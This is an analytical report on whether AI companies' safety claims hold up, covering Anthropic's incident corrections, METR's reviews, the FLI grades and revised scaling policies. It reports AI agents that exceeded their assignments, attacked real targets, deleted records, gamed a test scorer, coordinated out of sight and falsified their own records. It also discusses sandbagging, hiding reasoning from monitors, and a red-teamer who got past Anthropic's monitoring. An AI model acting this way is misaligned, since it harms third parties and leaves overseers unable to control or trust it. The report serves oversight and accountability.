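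Anthropic's first account of its own incidents understated its models' part in them. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, having come to believe that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. In July the company had also been reassured that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers later restarted that model from various points in the same test, it usually carried on attacking. Anthropic also reported in September that another model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account had not mentioned.

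Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering test records for METR, which was about to investigate. Its first search had missed those records. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the outside investigation helped uncover the incident.

A company can also leave the most embarrassing part out of a disclosure. In October, Anthropic described unwanted activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two sources told The New York Times, which Willison quotes, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

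A company that discloses a break-in may only be announcing what would soon have come out, because break-ins leave traces on other people's computers. Admissions about behaviour inside the company are more informative because outsiders could hardly have discovered it. Anthropic had reported in earlier system cards that one model justified price-fixing in a simulated business and another searched for users' passwords without permission. In September it added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When Anthropic recreated one of the break-ins as a test, Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

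These admissions harmed Anthropic more than they advertised its products. They are good evidence that its safety team can publish unwelcome results, including some that reflect badly on the team's own tests. But readers can't tell from them what share of such results the company publishes. Anthropic has promised a regular process for reporting on its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it discloses and when, which could make omissions easier to notice.

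### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, though not every expert graded every area.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
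| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On the underlying scale, where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and xAI 0.65. A few different judgements might have closed the small gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but the choice of experts is much less likely to explain the gap between either of them and xAI.

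An index like this can show whether a company has published a safety framework, let outsiders test its models before release, or protected employees who raise concerns, but not whether the company's own tests were sound. The institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and that it often can't tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, so the experts knew less about them. A company may therefore get a low grade only because it hasn't disclosed good work, or a high one only because it describes its work well.

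The ranking also depends on what the institute chose to count. Anthropic came first for information sharing, but in the study by Reuel and colleagues it averaged 0.51 for detail on social harms, behind OpenAI at 0.74 and Google at 1.30. The institute's indicators for information sharing include answering its own survey and endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now. A company could lose marks for disagreeing with that call even if it disclosed everything it knew. The experts chose how to weight each indicator, so readers can't tell how much these two indicators affected the grades.

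The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before any of the companies disclosed the break-ins. Its indicators cover both safety incidents and openness about them, so the next edition could penalise Anthropic for its models' conduct and reward it for reporting that conduct. If the penalty is larger, a company will get a better grade by keeping its next incident secret.

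## Have companies' safety findings held up when outsiders checked them?

Outsiders need to see the evidence behind a company's conclusions to judge whether its tests were sound. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has published several reviews based on such evidence, most of them about Anthropic.

METR's reviewers usually read the company's argument and private evidence, question the company's staff, and judge whether the argument supports its conclusion. They can also draw on METR's own tests of the same models, but they mostly don't repeat the company's tests. A favourable review therefore means that informed outsiders found the reasoning convincing, which is weaker evidence than a second laboratory getting the same result.

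### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, from the summer of 2025, was a forerunner of its risk reports. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, helps cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model secretly doing poor work on safety research, tampering with its successors' training data, or copying itself out of the company's systems. The company concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

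METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses 16 of Anthropic's claims. METR agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. METR saw the unredacted report, a critique of it by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

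Anthropic thought that because Opus 4 writes out its reasoning on hard problems, any scheming on a complex task would show up there. This was METR's main doubt. It replied that a model might not need to write down simple thoughts, such as noticing that it was in a test, and could in theory act on misaligned instincts without leaving an obvious trace. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4 and agreed that the risk was low, but suspected that Anthropic was overconfident about how well monitoring would work.

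Several of METR's smaller objections were also to reassuring arguments that proved less than Anthropic thought. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models fewer opportunities to do harm. METR thought a model might pretend anyway, to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better chance.

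An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before publishing its report, and the final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. The published report was therefore better than the one Anthropic's staff had produced without outside help.

METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February 11, 2026 and a revision from March 3, and recommended that readers use its review of the earlier version. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. The reviewers had an unredacted copy of the report and other private material. They also used METR (2026) measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, along with early results from tests that METR had not released.

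METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several of its supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model misbehaves. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

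This concern looks well founded in hindsight. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release checks had not revealed the misalignment behind its models' break-ins.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. So even if METR was right to agree with Anthropic's conclusion in March, its agreement doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at release.

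### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR was more critical of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. If AI models could do research without people, they might speed up the invention of weapons or of more powerful AI. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used Opus 4.6.

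METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people took part, the questions offered too few possible answers, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The mistake mattered more because so few people responded, and readers of Anthropic's summary could not have noticed it.

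More seriously, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. By the autumn, whether Anthropic's own models could do this had become the main question about them.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which anticipated Anthropic's corrections to the public report, still states that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

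METR's criticism of the company's reasoning is more informative than its agreement with the conclusion. Few people who study these models thought Opus 4.6 was about to cause a catastrophe, so a company that ran no tests could have called the risk very low and METR might still have agreed. But a company will need good reasoning when it eventually builds a model that is dangerous.

### The August 2026 report on acceleration

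By August the question of whether AI was accelerating research had become much harder to answer. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, partly because its best tests had become too easy for its models. METR saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's work, the public and private versions differ noticeably:

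| | Had AI made progress twice as fast? |
|---|---|
| Public report | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | The central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation | Figures in the private report for one leading indicator implied 1.97 |

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine a figure of 1.5, and would not suspect that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

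The number mattered because Anthropic's policy included a threshold for it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's contribution explains the acceleration, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

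In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about whether Anthropic's own threshold had been crossed, and thought it plausible that those models had already passed it. METR describes the threshold as an early warning.

Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and the company believed the estimate erred on the high side, but the threshold also applies if the company *expects* to reach a factor of 2. A company that thinks it is close to 2, and whose models are helping with more of the research each month, would need a reason to expect the pace to stay below 2. Cotra notes that in the same week as METR's review, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

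The August claim was hard for outsiders to judge at the time, for two reasons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed the threshold since its previous report, so readers could not simply compare the two assessments. Also, Anthropic published the report on August 14, but METR's review did not come out until November 5, 12 weeks later. Until then, people who followed the debate had only the public wording.

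### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how much Anthropic was accelerating as of October. Anthropic had given it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them.

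Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks that can be clearly described and graded. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) made a slightly broader claim than METR, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

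The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. The answer depends a good deal on how one makes the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |
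| METR's main analysis of the index | About 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that also includes other companies' models | 1.4 |

METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well as its own. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also too narrow, because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. The estimate is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up, but weak evidence that its pace more than doubled.

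Access to the unreleased models affected what outsiders could conclude. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once and then returned to their old pace of improvement. Scores for later internal models make that argument much less plausible. Mowshowitz also says that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, they did not simply find what they had hoped or expected to.

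METR also estimated that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up merely by increasing its training compute at a faster rate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this overlooks the computing power researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli uses a simple model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

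Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI helps researchers devise and write more experiments, they need more computing power to run them, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to provide it. Some of the acceleration would then come from the extra computing power. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below 50% after accounting for this. Tadepalli infers the increase in computing power from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR had seen private data on what the company did, so outsiders can't easily tell which of them is right. The dispute also matters for the threshold, whose second condition depends on what caused the acceleration.

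Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows that a figure this large could be consistent with models improving only twice as fast.

A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently training uses it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must find efficiency improvements perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, doubling the labour multiplies the rate of discovery by only the square root of 2, so researchers would have to work four to nine times (2² to 3²) as fast. Cotra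 raises this to about ten because researchers would use up the easy improvements sooner. Each step involves a guess, so the rough agreement with the poll may be a coincidence.

Cotra personally believed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily test either view.

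### Misalignment and the missing filters

Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the argument for this rating as the most formal in the report. Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misbehaviour it had not noticed was very unlikely to be widespread in a model's conduct. If one of these claims was wrong, Anthropic expected its safeguards to prevent most of the harm. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which was METR's main worry about Opus 4.6.

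In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only a report can spot gaps in its argument, but they have to assume that its test results are accurate. The review is therefore a much weaker check than METR's investigation of acceleration, even though misalignment may be the more serious danger.

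Anthropic itself discovered the most concrete failure of the period. In May 2025, it introduced models with classifiers, automatic filters that block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters did not cover conversations with contractors, and Anthropic had not noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the document, although most news coverage focused on the misalignment rating.

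The total of about 12 million conversations a month doesn't show how many were dangerous. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous members of the public to want a weapon. But anyone who assessed the risk during those months would have assumed that the filters were working. After Anthropic discovered the gap, it concluded that the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had said.

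METR's published reviews from this period covered sabotage and automated research, so they could not have been expected to find a gap in biological safeguards. With only a few outside reviews, one argument can be examined in great detail while a basic factual error elsewhere goes unnoticed.

Anthropic could probably have kept the gap to itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts it did not have to reveal. He considered the report moderately good news, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

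### Checks on other companies

There is less comparable evidence about other companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as its own. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which more readily helped with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models followed developers' instructions well when these conflicted with a user's request. On questions designed to get a model to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

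A company has a reason to find fault with a rival's model, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is more believable than similar praise from OpenAI would have been. But each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have made both more polite. Each ran its own tests, so the exercise did not show whether the results in the other's system cards were accurate.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a rogue deployment, in which they would keep running without the company's permission. This was a pilot, and METR was making its own assessment, so the report is better evidence that four competitors will share information with an outsider than that their public claims are true.

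METR has also tested the companies' safeguards directly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and got past the company's monitoring with modest effort. The monitoring would have caught the researcher almost immediately, though, if it had also covered their notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. It has also red-teamed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

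The most detailed outside investigation of any company besides Anthropic concerned the attack on Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had helped compromise some of Hugging Face's systems (Shivam, 2026, *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*). On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a secret message board to carry out the attack. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day.

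Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had taken part in the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

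The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability in which mistakes had made some tasks impossible. Those with impossible tasks looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They shared their discoveries, assigned work to each other, and sometimes risked failing their own task to gain information for the group. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that this was outside their assignment and did it anyway.

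OpenAI's first announcement wasn't false, because a company can run one model as hundreds of separate agents. But a reader in July would have pictured a much smaller event. Some of the difference is understandable, since OpenAI was still investigating. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the message board before METR published anything, and METR for adding detail and independently confirming the coordination.

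The investigators did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI also decided what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period investigated as July 7 to July 13. METR says the agreed period began on June 26, but nearly all the records it reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response.

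Within those limits, OpenAI was cooperative. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice and gave them a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. The three researchers still had too much material to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated also contained small falsifications by the agents themselves, which is also a problem for any safety team that relies on such records.

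### Do the mistakes favour the companies?

Sorting the clearest problems by type shows how rarely a reviewer has caught a company in a false conclusion:

| Type of problem | Example | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | Anthropic's earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, given while some filters were off | Anthropic |
| Weak support | The staff survey on automated research, and the alignment tests of Opus 4.6 | METR |
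| Slanted wording | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | METR |
| Omission | A missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a negative | METR |
| Omission | The number of agents in OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI and METR |

The early warning threshold might belong in the first row as well, but METR said only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed it.

All of these problems made a company or its models look safer than the fuller evidence did. (This assumes that a negative survey answer meant the model could *not* do some research task, which seems likely.) We would expect such errors from a biased team, but they also result partly from how the reviews work. Anthropic gives METR an argument that the risk is low and asks what is wrong with it, so almost anything METR finds will be a reason to think the risk might be higher. A reviewer looking for dangers Anthropic had exaggerated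 would find different mistakes.

Honest staff can also make one-sided errors if they check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones. Someone usually looks for a fault in a test that suggests a model is dangerous, but nobody has much reason to look when every filter appears to be working. This may be how the gap in the biological safeguards lasted for eleven months. Outside reviewers are especially useful here because they can question results that everyone inside was happy to accept.

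There is some evidence against a deliberate slant. Anthropic raised its own rating for misalignment and gave METR the private figures that showed its public wording was weak. A company trying to mislead METR would have made the private report match the public one.

None of these checks shows how often a company would call a dangerous model safe, which mattered most in the invented example of two safety teams. METR agreed that the risk was low for every model in its sabotage and automated-research reviews, so those reviews can't show whether Anthropic's tests would have caught a model that METR considered dangerous.

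The evidence also comes only from companies that agreed to provide it. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial assessments of frontier risks. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's latest grading, are not among them. Companies that expect to do badly have more reason to refuse, so the findings of the companies METR has checked are probably more reliable than those of the rest of the industry.

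Counting known errors is a poor way to compare companies because it penalises those that allow inspection. Anthropic has more documented mistakes in this section than any other company, largely because METR has examined more of its work. If a company has never let anyone see its private risk assessments, outsiders can't tell whether it describes them too favourably in public.

Concern about how companies will react can affect what outside reviewers write. METR says it was aware during the Hugging Face investigation that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

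## What happened when safety work conflicted with a launch, a budget or a rule?

The best evidence of whether a safety team's work changes what its company does comes from decisions where safety would have meant spending money, losing time or accepting restrictions. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from the companies, people who have left them and journalists' anonymous sources, all of whom have reasons to tell the story in a particular way.

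### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that.

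Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI gave the team a much smaller amount in its quarterly budgets and routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

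The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody had told the team whether it would get 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. At an even rate, the team should have received about 4% of the July 2023 total by the time it closed. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1–2%. That figure and the 4% may refer to different totals, because OpenAI kept buying more computing power. There was probably a shortfall, but a smaller one than comparing 20% with 1% suggests.

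Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever's departure became public. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OODAloop quotes him as writing that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and, as Goldman (2024) reported, merged the team's work into its wider research.

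Leike's account deserves more weight than the anonymous ones, because he gave his name and knew what his team had asked for. But the sources disagreed about why the team was short of computing power. Five told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team suffered partly because its leader had lost a power struggle, and we can infer less about how much OpenAI's other leaders valued the research.

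Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They wanted to emphasise testing models in development over theorising about future ones. That is a defensible research strategy, but it favours the work a company needs for its next launch. By 2026 OpenAI was using a lot of computing power for monitoring, but this was to control the models it already had.

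More safety researchers had left OpenAI by August 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight, including another cofounder, John Schulman. He moved to Anthropic but said publicly that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, so a list of departures can't show why people left.

OpenAI has since closed other teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was splitting up his AGI Readiness team. In February 2026 the company disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, and called the change a routine reorganisation. The disputed report about Preparedness followed in July. Members of a closed team may continue their work elsewhere, but they may no longer have a leader who can argue for their budget. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment had already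 lost the only person with enough influence to do so.

### Time to test before a launch

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported complaints that the company had rushed the safety tests. The Verge quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, as saying the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety. It also quotes an unnamed representative, who acknowledged that the company had compressed the review into a single week and said this was "just not the best way to do it". The testers may have completed every planned test in that week, as Held implied, but the representative's admission is more informative because it embarrassed the company.

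In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation speeds up existing tests but helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing.

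Google had a similar problem with disclosure that spring. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. Until then, users had to trust tests they could not read about.

OpenAI also postponed a launch that year. It had promised an open model, but Altman announced a delay so that staff could do more safety tests, because a company can't take back such a model once it's released. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that this was the second delay in four weeks, and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a competing model the same week. OpenAI released its own in August. It lost some time in a competitive market, but much less revenue than if it had delayed a flagship product, because the open model was free to download.

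The public has less evidence about how long testers had in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after deciding that it might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Testing had begun before that decision, so outsiders can't tell from the interval how long testing lasted. They also don't know whether any testers asked for more time.

A launch date may also have become a less useful deadline for safety work, because companies use their models internally long before they release them. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left some safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Testers have a good reason to do this, because they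 can't measure what a model can do if a filter blocks its attempts. But the company then needs strong protections around the test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic found that theirs were too weak.

Anthropic has described a conflict between speed and checking during training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives rewards for success. A badly designed environment can teach it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring its staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some of the faulty ones, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the model continued to train on them. This happened because the safety staff had more to check than they could manage, and it didn't require anyone to overrule them.

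### Rules that companies rewrote

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

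Anthropic gave a fuller explanation when it published the new version. It said its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. It also said that the federal government had done little on AI safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections for more capable models. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

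Anthropic had not yet defined most of the protections for those higher levels. It says it could have defined them to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That is a fair point in its favour, because few people would have noticed a weak definition, whereas an open repeal lets critics see what the company has given up.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the promise to pause was the only part of the original policy that bound the company. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made that promise. By June 2026 its valuation was $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), so a long pause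 would by then have cost shareholders far more.

Anthropic did keep the policy's earlier and cheaper requirements. In May 2025 it introduced the stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons that the policy called for, at what it describes as reasonable cost. Then, before it had to meet the next level of requirements, it withdrew its promise to pause. A company interested only in revenue would have done the same, and so would one that sincerely believed pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals.

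Under the revised policy, Anthropic will still delay development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither case covers a close race against a careless rival, when a delay would set Anthropic back most. An April revision clarified that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the July text says that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither requires it to.

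OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their own rules depend partly on what competitors do:

| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Hold back a model, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready (May 2024) | Adopting the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones (February 2025) |
| OpenAI | Deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards is medium or lower (December 2023) | Requirements may change if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
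| Anthropic | Pause if the required protections are not ready (September 2023) | Delay only in the two competitive situations above (February 2026) |

Under the conditions of its exception, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Even so, the three revisions could reinforce each other. One careless release by another developer could give OpenAI a reason to relax its requirements, which could then give the other two companies less reason to keep theirs.

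Some smaller revisions also made Anthropic's rules easier to meet. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late. It then extended the required interval from three months to six, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it introduced the stronger protections, it decided that its new security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then it had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but the company made the standard less demanding just as it had to meet it.

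Other revisions made the rules stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. The change was justified because the Hugging Face attack took place before any launch.

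### The threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice within five months, and later announced that it had met it:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| February 24 | A model crosses the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2 | This means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity |
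| July 8 | The threshold does not apply if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI |
| August 14 | The company has not crossed it |
| October | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| November 10 | The company has met it |

The two revisions excluded cases that some readers would have counted. The August risk report assessed the company's models as of July 15, a week after the July revision took effect. METR later thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it was trying to identify the point where AI begins to dramatically speed up its own development, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording probably fits that purpose better, because AI that merely keeps progress from slowing down may not be about to set off a runaway acceleration.

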